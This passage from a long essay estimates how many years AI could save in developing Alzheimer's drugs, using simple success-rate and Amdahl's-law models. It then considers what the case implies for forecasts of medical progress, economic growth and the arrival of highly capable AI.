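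Alzheimer's researchers already had molecules that bound their targets. Solanezumab bound amyloid and gosuranemab bound tau, but neither clearly slowed the disease. Better binding would have done little for either drug. AI could have helped more in designing the shuttle that carries trontinemab into the brain.

### Hypotheses about Alzheimer's

AI has also started to propose explanations of the disease. In November 2025 the company Edison Scientific described Kosmos, an AI agent that reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a single run. Using data on gene activity in aging mice, Kosmos found that a group of genes called flippases had become less active in nerve cells of the entorhinal cortex, a memory region. These genes help keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell's membrane. When the molecule appears on the outside, immune cells eat the cell. The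 drop in flippase activity is therefore a possible reason why these nerve cells die first in Alzheimer's.

The idea is specific enough to test, for instance by restoring the genes in mice and counting the surviving cells. It needs testing because outside scientists who checked a set of statements from Kosmos's reports judged 79% of them accurate overall, but only 58% of those that interpreted the findings.

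Two other ideas have been tested in the laboratory. In April 2025 Sheng Zhong's group at the University of California, San Diego, reported on the first, which involves PHGDH, an enzyme whose levels rise as Alzheimer's gets worse. AI software for predicting protein structures showed that part of the enzyme resembles proteins that switch genes on and off, a likeness that isn't visible in its sequence. Experiments then suggested that PHGDH switches on genes that promote the disease. An existing compound that blocks PHGDH improved memory in mice. The AI prediction was an important clue, but the group had already been studying PHGDH for years.

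In July 2025 researchers at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, used software to look for drugs that reverse the changes in gene activity seen in patients' brain cells. They started with about 1,300 drugs, narrowed the list using the medical records of 1.4 million older people, and picked two cancer drugs. Letrozole acted mainly on the changes in nerve cells, and irinotecan acted on those in supporting cells. Together the drugs reduced tau and restored memory in mice with both amyloid and tau mutations.

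Both groups confirmed their ideas in engineered mice, and results in such mice have misled companies for 30 years. Medical records are not much more reliable. In 2021 a Cleveland Clinic group used AI to identify sildenafil (Viagra) as a possible treatment, then found that people who took it were 69% less likely to get an Alzheimer's diagnosis. A year later another group compared people taking sildenafil for a lung condition with people taking a different drug for the same condition and found no difference in Alzheimer's risk. The lanabecestat reanalysis also has yet to be tested in other patients.

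The number of ideas is growing quickly. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Virtual Biotech* (2026) describes a Stanford project in which 37,000 AI agents, organized into departments like those of a drug company, examined hypotheses from drug research in three test cases. If agents can produce good hypotheses at that rate, there will be too few experiments to determine which ones are true in people.

### The Bender perspective and the reply to it

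Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Shaywitz and Scannell, make a similar point about drug discovery as a whole in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. According to Shaywitz, they say that AI is used throughout the industry but its effects don't show up in productivity statistics, and they call the evidence of clinical benefit "disappointingly limited."

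One analysis compared the effects of AI improving the speed, cost or success rate of each stage of drug development by the same amount. Raising the success rate in human trials, especially around Phase 2, helped most. Yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are more available. Shaywitz says AI also needs a clear goal and quick, cheap, trustworthy feedback, which is mostly missing when the question is whether a drug will help a patient.

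Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, holds much the same view. She thinks AI is getting good at designing drugs, but often for the wrong targets. In 2024, 37 targets each had more than 50 drugs aimed at them, and together they accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings. Koller wants more measurements of how human cells respond when scientists disturb them, which is also what her company does. She doesn't think researchers need a complete model of human biology before they can make medicines.

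This assessment is based on older systems. A drug with Phase 2 results by 2026 usually came from software several years old, so how it performed in trials is little evidence of what GPT-6.2 can do. The perspective was published before OpenAI announced its protein designs. The forecasting studies also tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

The reply is convincing for molecule design, where a laboratory can check a new model's work within weeks, but less so for choosing targets in Alzheimer's. Bender and colleagues blame the weak record largely on data that don't predict what happens in patients, and a better model trained on the same data would have the same problem. A better model could plan experiments that produce better data, but AI has almost no record yet as a researcher in Alzheimer's.

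It will take years to find out. Suppose a company began designing an Alzheimer's drug in December 2026 and was ready for human trials in 30 months, as Insilico was. If Phases 1 and 2 then took as long as they usually do for Alzheimer's drugs, the Phase 2 results would arrive in late 2032.

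## How many years AI could have saved: a worked estimate

Designing a drug faster saves years only if the drug works, and Alzheimer's drugs rarely do. The time AI could have saved therefore depends on how long each attempt takes and how many attempts come before a success. Success here means approval of a drug at least as good as lecanemab. The calculation below uses round numbers and is only an illustration.

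### Speeding up one program

Suppose a drug program takes 13 years, with 5 spent on laboratory work and 8 on human trials and regulatory review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, that work takes six months and the whole program takes 8.5 years, which is only about 1.5 times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers that can speed up only part of a calculation:

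speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up (5 ÷ 13, or 0.38), and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Even if laboratory work took no time, the program would still need 8 years, a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

These inputs favor AI. The stage lengths given earlier, 50 months in the laboratory and 110 in trials and review, would give an overall speed-up of 1.4 times. A tenfold speed-up in laboratory work is also more than anyone has shown. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (a review, not the Bender perspective of the same title) compares the 18 months of laboratory work on rentosertib with the usual four to five years, a speed-up of about three times.

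AI could save some time in trials too. Deep Phenotype divides the same eight years of a typical drug's trials and review into 54 months of treating and following patients, 16 months of review and 26 months of operational work, such as opening trial sites and cleaning data. It assumes AI could remove 40% to 60% of the operational work, or 10 to 16 months, which would shorten the 8.5-year program to between 7.2 and 7.6 years. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026), which covers a Tufts University analysis of cancer trials, also reports possible savings of months. Alzheimer's trials recruit unusually slowly, so AI may be able to save more time in them.

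### Choosing better drugs

If each program has a 5% chance of success and companies run them one at a time, they need 20 on average for one success. *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics* (Lo, Ho and colleagues, 2013) calculates an expected wait of 200 years this way, assuming 10 years per program. At 13 years each, the wait would be 260 years.

Companies actually run many programs at once. Suppose they run ten in each round and start a new round only if all ten fail. If the programs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a round is:

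1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each program's chance of success and n is the number of programs. With p at 5% and n at 10, this comes to 40%. The expected number of rounds is 1 divided by 0.40, or about 2.5, and 2.5 rounds of 13 years take about 32 years.

If better choices raised each program's chance of success to 20%, a round would have an 89% chance of success and the expected number of rounds would fall to 1.1. The table shows the expected wait in years.

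| | 5% chance each | 20% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| Normal laboratory work | 32 | 15 |
| Laboratory work ten times faster | 21 | 9.5 |

Speed alone saves about 11 years, better choices alone save about 18, and the two together save about 23. The combined saving is less than the sum of the two because with fewer rounds there is less laboratory time to save. These figures are averages, and at 5% with normal laboratory work, there is still about a one-in-five chance of no success after 39 years.

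Both percentages are disputable. The 5% is the approval rate given earlier, which is generous for drugs that slow the disease. If the chance were 1 in 230, the rate Cummings and colleagues found for 2002 to 2012, the expected wait would be about 300 years.

A rise to 20% is ambitious. AstraZeneca achieved a similar rise after tightening its decision rules, but BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the company's data covered well-established targets rather than new biology. One estimate cited by Deep Phenotype is that about 14% of drugs entering human trials win approval across all diseases. To reach 20%, AI would have to make Alzheimer's drugs succeed more often than the average drug.

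Genetics offers a more modest benchmark. Deep Phenotype cites a 2024 analysis in which drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Multiplying a 5% success rate by 2.6 gives 13%, which implies a wait of 17 years with normal laboratory work. But amyloid had strong genetic support, and most drugs targeting it failed.

### When ten programs share one idea

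The calculation so far assumes that the ten programs succeed or fail independently. That assumption is wrong if they all depend on the same idea about the disease, because they will all fail if the idea is wrong.

Suppose each idea has a 25% chance of being right, and a drug has a 20% chance of success if its idea is right and none otherwise. Each program still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that a round succeeds now depends on how many different ideas the ten programs test. The table assumes normal laboratory work and new ideas in every round.

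| Ideas tested by ten programs | Chance that a round succeeds | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 58 years |
| 2 | 31% | 42 years |
| 5 | 38% | 35 years |
| 10 | 40% | 32 years |

Backing five ideas instead of one saves about 23 years, even if no drug is better and no experiment is faster. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra ideas, so a field could put most of its money into its favorite idea and still benefit from backing a few others.

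Lo and colleagues proposed a fund to pay for many varied Alzheimer's programs at once. MIT News' *How a new approach to funding Alzheimer’s research could pay off* describes a $38.4 billion version with 64 programs, and says that 150 programs would have a 99.59% chance of producing at least two successes. That figure is correct if each program has an independent 5% chance of success. If all 150 depended on one idea with a 25% chance of being right, the chance of any success could not exceed 25%.

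Lo and colleagues modeled this by asking specialists whether each pair of programs would tend to succeed or fail together, then turning the answers into correlations of 10%, 40% or 80%. In an early version with 49 programs, investors lost an average of 6% a year. This suggests that companies had a financial reason not to pay for so much variety, and that better advice from an AI wouldn't have removed it.

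The trial record also suggests that programs were not independent, or that their chances were below 5%. With 64 independent programs at 5% each, the chance of at least one success is 96%. Yet by mid-2021 more than 100 drugs had failed, and the only disease-modifying drug with US approval was the disputed aducanumab. We can't tell from the record how much of this failure came from shared ideas and how much from poor odds for each drug.

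The expected wait also depends on how long a field keeps trying an idea. If all ten programs share an idea and companies give each idea two rounds before moving on, the wait rises from 58 years to about 93. In this example they should move on after one round, because ten failures reduce the chance that the idea is right from 25% to about 3%.

But failures of bad drugs are weaker evidence against the idea behind them. If each drug had only a 5% chance of working even if the idea was right, ten failures would leave a 17% chance that the idea was right. This is closer to what happened with amyloid, since many of the early drugs did not clear plaques. An AI that gave up on amyloid after those failures would have missed lecanemab.

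### Three kinds of AI, three start dates

The three kinds of AI change different inputs. An AI reader helps companies avoid bad drugs but doesn't speed anything up. In the earlier tally, one to three of the six failures could plausibly count as missed. If a reader had prevented two of every six failures, and companies had replaced those drugs with others that passed the same check, the success rate would have risen from 5% to about 7%. A later start would give the reader more evidence, but fewer drugs had obvious flaws by then, so the estimate uses the same rate for all three start dates.

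An AI designer speeds up laboratory work but leaves the success rate at 5%, because someone else picks the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* likewise concludes that AI does not yet reduce the uncertainty about whether hitting a target will help patients. The estimate assumes that the designer makes laboratory work only twice as fast from 1995, because protein data were scarce then, but three times as fast from 2005 and ten times as fast from 2015.

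An AI researcher gets the same increase in speed and eventually raises the success rate to 20%. If Teslo's argument in Asimov Press is right, that improvement has to wait for data from human trials. The estimate therefore assumes two rounds at 5% before the improvement if the researcher starts in 1995, one round if it starts in 2005, and none if it starts in 2015, when it could learn from the first large failures.

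| Start | No AI | Reader | Designer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 32 years | 24 years | 26 years | 21 years |
| 2005 | 32 years | 24 years | 24 years | 16 years |
| 2015 | 32 years | 24 years | 21 years | 9.5 years |

All of these waits assume ten independent programs starting from nothing. An AI researcher starting in 1995 would have had a successful drug around 2016, one starting in 2005 would have had one in 2021, and one starting in 2015 would have had one in about 2025. Lecanemab won its first approval in 2023. The 2015 researcher saves the most time compared with having no AI, but its drug arrives after lecanemab because lecanemab was already in Phase 2 in 2015.

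AI would have saved less time on lecanemab itself. The mouse antibody existed in 2005, and the first human trial began in 2010. AI antibody design could have shortened that gap, but even removing it would have brought approval forward only to about 2018. From 2015, faster recruitment and paperwork might have saved about a year. A much better drug would have needed its own program, and one started in 2015 would have taken at least eight years to reach approval, however good the AI.

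### If treatment has to start before symptoms

The estimate of eight years for trials and review is for a drug tested in patients who already have symptoms. If a drug works well only in people without symptoms, Phase 3 could take about eight years instead of four, based on the expected length of lecanemab's trial in such people. That would raise the time for trials and review to 12 years and the whole program to 17.

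With ten independent programs, each with a 5% chance of success, making laboratory work ten times faster cuts the expected wait from 42 years to 31, a speed-up of only 1.4. Also raising each program's chance of success to 20% cuts the wait to 14 years. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug on its first day, the wait would be 12 years, unless regulators accepted a biomarker instead of evidence that people stayed well. Trials that treated people at the very start of the disease could take even longer.

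### Which input matters most

Each view of what went wrong implies a different change to the model. The sizes of the changes below are guesses, meant to favor each view. The last row is the exception and shows what happens if the biology sets the limit.

| View | Change to the inputs | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence would have found a treatment | 20% chance each, laboratory work ten times faster, successful round four years shorter | From 32 to 5.5 years |
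| The field pursued the wrong idea | Ten ideas instead of one | From 58 to 32 years |
| Experiments were slow and animal tests misled | Trials and review take four years instead of eight, chance doubles to 10% | From 32 to 14 years |
| Trials enrolled the wrong patients | Chance rises to 8% | From 32 to 23 years |
| The biology sets the limit | Laboratory work ten times faster, but trials and review take 12 years | From 32 to 31 years |

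The first row includes a shorter successful round because a smaller, quicker trial can show that a very strong drug works. Failed rounds still run their full length. In the last row, the longer trials cancel almost all the time saved in the laboratory.

When success is rare, the chance that each program works matters most. Doubling it from 5% to 10% cuts the wait from 32 years to 20, as much time as AI could save by eliminating laboratory work. That doubling would not require extraordinarily accurate predictions. Skeptics in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) worry that about 90% of new drugs in general will keep failing despite AI, but that rate would be a great improvement for Alzheimer's.

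More money could shorten the wait nearly as much as better choices could. Running 20 independent programs, each with a 5% chance of success, also gives a wait of about 20 years. It is hard to find 20 that are really independent, but an AI reader could help with that even if it couldn't tell which idea was right.

Once AI has made success likely, trial length becomes the main limit on speed. In the case with a 20% chance of success and fast laboratory work, trials and review account for about 9 of the 9.5 years. Raising the chance from 20% to 100% would save only one more year, while halving the time for trials and review would save about 4.5 years.

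## What the case implies for forecasts of medicine and transformative AI

The Alzheimer's record is good evidence about how fast very capable AI will improve medicine, at least for some diseases. It is weaker evidence about how fast such AI will make the economy grow, and it has almost no bearing on when such AI will arrive. People who cite Alzheimer's in arguments about AI often don't separate these three forecasts.

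### When very capable AI arrives

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who questioned Amodei about clinical trials, changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

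Other forecasts vary widely. Two weeks later Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a burst of AI progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

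Alzheimer's helps little in choosing between these forecasts because AI research runs on computers. A researcher with an idea for training a better model can try it on a small one and soon measure how well that model predicts text it has never seen. Patel mentions the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before its publication in 2017. Anyone who had the idea in 2015 could have tested it on the computers of the time. An AI that guessed in 1995 that clearing plaques would slow Alzheimer's would have needed an antibody, a way to see plaques in living people and an 18-month trial to test that idea.

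In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel responds to Cindy Wu's criticism that he skips the hard part, which is defining a measure of progress that an AI can't game. He replies that AI developers already have good general measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Alzheimer's researchers did have the problem Wu describes, since many drugs that reduced plaques in mice failed in people. But they needed years of human trials to discover it, while an AI developer can try a new model on different tasks as soon as it is trained.

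Erdil isn't convinced that AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing power and data. He may be right, but the time Alzheimer's patients take to decline is a separate constraint and isn't evidence either way.

According to Patel, in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had been stuck on it for decades, so the failure of many able people over many years is weak evidence that greater intelligence wouldn't help. But the missing input in mathematics was reasoning, and a computer can check a proof line by line, which no one can do for the claim that removing amyloid at 60 prevents dementia at 75.

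### Can medicine compress a century into a decade?

The best-known forecast for medicine is Amodei's "compressed 21st century," in which powerful AI speeds up biological progress about tenfold, delivering the next 50 to 100 years of it in five to ten years. He is very skeptical of getting a century's progress in one year, because scientists have to repeat some experiments and each takes time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since many projects could run side by side.

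Amodei's forecast period begins when powerful AI arrives, which he thought in October 2024 could be as early as 2026. If it arrived then, the results would come between 2031 and 2036. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years. In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's IPO, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that medical experts saw no chance of a complete cure by then, because trials take so long.

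He now makes a stronger claim about Alzheimer's, with nearly the same deadline. In the essay, he wrote that there was a good chance it could eventually be prevented, but that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For Alzheimer's to be a relic by late 2036, prevention would have to work and reach nearly everyone at risk, and millions of people who already have the disease would need a cure.

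A tenfold speed-up also can't apply evenly to every disease. In the years-saved model, a tenth of the 32-year wait without AI would be 3.2 years, less than half the time needed for trials and review. Even the inputs most favorable to AI gave only about a sixfold speed-up. If treatment had to start before symptoms, faster laboratory work and better choices together gave about a threefold speed-up. Biology as a whole could still speed up tenfold if other areas moved faster than Alzheimer's.

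Under the same model, there is little time to get a drug approved before 2036. Suppose AI began ten programs in December 2026 and finished the laboratory work in six months. At the usual pace of trials and review, the first approval would come in mid-2035, leaving no time for a second round. A drug so strong that it needed only four years of trials and review could be approved in mid-2031. If the drug had to treat people without symptoms, approval would come in about 2039. So Amodei's date is possible for a very good drug, but nearly everything would have to go right the first time, and he expects drug development to need "a few tries."

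Specialists in the disease are more cautious. The 2026 *World Alzheimer Report* described a cure as still far away but "a more palpable prospect than ever before" (reported in Cassella, 2026, *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*). Even Schneider-Joseph, one of the amyloid hypothesis's firmest defenders, is betting only that some treatment will slow decline by 75% in a trial by 2037.

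Some newer evidence does support Amodei's argument about discoveries. Mion reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, has found a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes. That is close to Amodei's original example, CRISPR. If it turns out to be useful, AI will have made the kind of discovery he thinks drives biology. Turning it into a treatment would still take a lot of work. Regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine in 2023, 11 years after biochemists turned CRISPR into a tool.

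### Bottlenecks that Alzheimer's drugs rarely reached

Jacob Trefethen counts ten bottlenecks in developing medicines. He thinks the next five to ten years will disprove both popular views of AI in medicine, that it is simply overhyped and that it will soon solve disease. In *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen discuss discovery, animal models, proof that a drug works, safety, manufacturing, funding and public trust.

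Because most of the failures in Alzheimer's drug development were hidden by animal models or exposed when researchers tried to prove benefit, the record is strong evidence about those stages but poor evidence about manufacturing and trust, which matter most once a drug works. A forecaster who assumes that AI will fix the problems Alzheimer's researchers had, but overlooks manufacturing and trust, will therefore be too optimistic.

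Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, argues that markets often hold medicine back more than science does. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes her example of new antibiotics. Doctors have to use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company with an excellent new antibiotic may sell very little of it. Companies may also abandon an effective drug because its patent is about to expire.

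Javorsky's argument fits lithium orotate, which no company has a reason to test, but it doesn't explain the main Alzheimer's failures, because companies expected huge sales and spent heavily on trials. A large market therefore isn't enough to produce a good drug. Antibiotics show that good science isn't enough either, and AI would do little for them until someone changed how companies get paid for them.

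Other skeptics doubt the AI itself. In March 2026 David Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab, said that AI was far from curing cancer. He told a podcast that language models are "not particularly good" at questions of biology and chemistry because they learn from human language (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That objection is now much weaker, because by November general-purpose models were designing proteins that bound their targets. Skeptics can still rightly object that binding a target isn't the same as helping a patient.

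### How fast the economy grows

Economists who study AI and growth make a similar bottleneck argument. Charles Jones of Stanford points out that an ordinary desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog that quotes him, adds that the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

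*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this into a model of the whole economy. Production depends on many tasks, all of them essential, so the slowest ones limit the total. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. These numbers are preliminary.

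Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to disagreement over these weak links. For example, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, but the blogger at Bayesian Investor (2026) expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. In his essay, Amodei is more restrained about growth than about disease, and calls 20% a year in the developing world a "dream scenario."

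Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies the same idea to research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), he asks how much faster a field could go if AI became infinitely good at the tasks it can do. For a typical field, his model implies this limit:

largest speed-up = 1 ÷ r²

Here r is the share of the original research budget spent on tasks AI can't do. Jones assumes that people account for two thirds of research spending, and machines and materials for the rest. If machines and materials became infinitely productive, r would be 2/3 and research would go 2.25 times faster. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would go at most 4 times faster, and if it took over 90% of them, at most 225 times faster. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up, which would require AI to take over about half of the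 human tasks.

He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and perhaps modest gains in drug development, where much of the work is running experiments.

The formula squares r because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the tasks that remain. But extra money can't make an 18-month trial finish in six months, so Amdahl's law, which doesn't square r, is more accurate for a single Alzheimer's program. If the tasks AI can't do make up 60% of the work, the maximum speedup is 2.8 times when money can accelerate those tasks and 1.7 times when it can't.

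Jones's model is too pessimistic in another way. It treats every task as necessary, but most of the work on Alzheimer's drugs went into drugs that failed. An AI that chose better drugs to test would make many of the failed trials unnecessary. In the years-saved model, better choices and fast laboratory work together gave a speed-up of 3.4 times, although the trials were no faster.

Alzheimer's drug development is an example of how one slow task can hold back a whole field, which gives some support to the economists. But most of the economy doesn't have to wait on slow changes in the brain. A chip factory can learn from a change to its process within weeks or months, and a software company can do so within hours. Economic growth could therefore accelerate sharply even if Alzheimer's trials still took 18 months.

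Barnett and colleagues, including Erdil, argue that the size of the economy, rather than medical research, is what limits medical progress. If they are right, a forecast for Alzheimer's treatments has to start with a forecast of economic growth.

### Is Alzheimer's a fair sample?

Alzheimer's comes up in these arguments because its drugs failed. Critics of AI have hundreds of diseases to choose from, so they could always find one that had resisted decades of effort, whether the returns to intelligence in medicine were high or low. The existence of such a disease is therefore almost no evidence either way. The reasons Alzheimer's drugs failed are better evidence, because a forecaster can check whether they apply to other diseases.

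COVID-19 is the favorite example of people who expect AI to speed up medicine. Amodei notes that the mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months and thinks two would have been enough. Moderna chose its vaccine design within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, so even a perfect AI designer could have saved only days at that step. Manufacturing and trials took most of the remaining time.

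Those trials were fast because infections were common and the vaccine worked extremely well. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people from late July 2020 and had a clear answer by November. Of the first 170 people to fall ill, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. Governments had also paid for factories before anyone knew the results. Researchers already knew which viral protein to target, from years of work on related viruses.

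Identifying a virus isn't always enough to produce a vaccine. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, but it mutates quickly and hides inside cells, and large vaccine trials were still failing in 2020 and 2023. COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year, while HIV has had none in 40, so a forecast based on either virus alone could be wrong by decades for another disease.

GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity took decades to develop, though they seem to have appeared suddenly. Researchers showed in 1987 that the hormone GLP-1 makes the body release insulin. The first drug based on it won approval for diabetes in 2005, and semaglutide won approval for obesity in 2021. Part of the delay supports Amodei's argument, because Pfizer gave up an early GLP-1 project around 1990 that a better judge of the evidence might have continued.

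Semaglutide was much easier to test for weight loss than for Alzheimer's. In one trial of 1,961 people, those on semaglutide lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% on placebo. The same drug later failed to slow Alzheimer's. Novo Nordisk had the same skills and resources both times, but it knew far more about how the drug affected appetite than about how it might affect dementia.

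Cystic fibrosis is the best case for an AI that designs drugs. The news site Transformer contrasts it with Alzheimer's because cystic fibrosis has a single molecular cause, a faulty protein that lets thick mucus build up in the lungs. Researchers found the gene in 1989. They could test drugs on patients' airway cells and use a breathing test to tell within weeks whether a drug worked. Even so, the first drug to act on the faulty protein didn't arrive until 2012, and it helped only a few percent of patients. A combination that could help about 90% followed in 2019. Much of that time was spent finding and improving molecules, which AI can now do faster.

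But a single known cause doesn't guarantee quick progress against a brain disease. Researchers found the gene for Huntington's, a fatal inherited brain disease, in 1993. In 2021 Roche stopped giving patients tominersen, an antisense drug like diranersen, in a Phase 3 trial because the possible benefits didn't outweigh the risks, even though the drug lowered the faulty protein. Progress has also been slow in inherited Alzheimer's, where scientists have known the mutations for over 30 years and still have only a hint of prevention in 22 people.

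Across these cases, medicine moved fastest when researchers knew what to target and could see quickly whether a drug helped. Researchers working on the common form of Alzheimer's have had neither advantage, so progress on it is near the slow end of the range.

### What a forecaster should change

The more a disease resembles Alzheimer's, the more the Alzheimer's record should change forecasts about it. The table gives one interpretation of the cases above.

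| Kind of disease | Example | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause, quick results | Cystic fibrosis | Almost none |
| Known cause, slow results | Huntington's disease | Expect good molecules soon, but years of waiting for proof |
| Disputed cause, slow results | Common Alzheimer's | Expect a speed-up nearer three times than ten |
| Drugs that earn too little | New antibiotics | Give more weight to how companies get paid than to AI |

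The threefold figure is a rough estimate from an illustrative model. It would rise if regulators came to trust a surrogate endpoint that showed within months whether a drug would help. For people without symptoms, such an endpoint could save more time than any improvement in drug design. It would matter much less for cystic fibrosis, where a breathing test already gives a quick answer.

Nearly any Alzheimer's drug approved before about 2032 will already have been in development in 2026, as trontinemab and diranersen were. Forecasts for those years should depend mainly on those drugs' trial results, and even a sudden leap in AI should change the forecasts only a little. From 2032 to about 2040, drugs that AI started could arrive, but there will be time for only one or two rounds of trials, so how often AI picks the right target will matter most.

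The past record is a much poorer guide to what happens after 2040. By then, AI researchers would have had more than a decade to build better laboratory models, find surrogate endpoints and follow people from before their symptoms began. Amodei expects this slow work to loosen the limits on what intelligence can achieve. A forecaster can therefore doubt that Alzheimer's will be gone by 2036 and still expect AI to defeat it eventually.

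For many forecasters, uncertainty about when very capable AI will arrive will matter more than any uncertainty in the Alzheimer's record. Suppose an effective drug requires AI better than any human expert and then takes 8.5 years to develop. The drug would win approval in about 2038 if such AI arrives in 2030, as Patel expects, or in about 2048 if it arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation. A drug strong enough to shorten its trials would be approved about four years earlier in either case, which is less than half the ten-year gap between the two dates.
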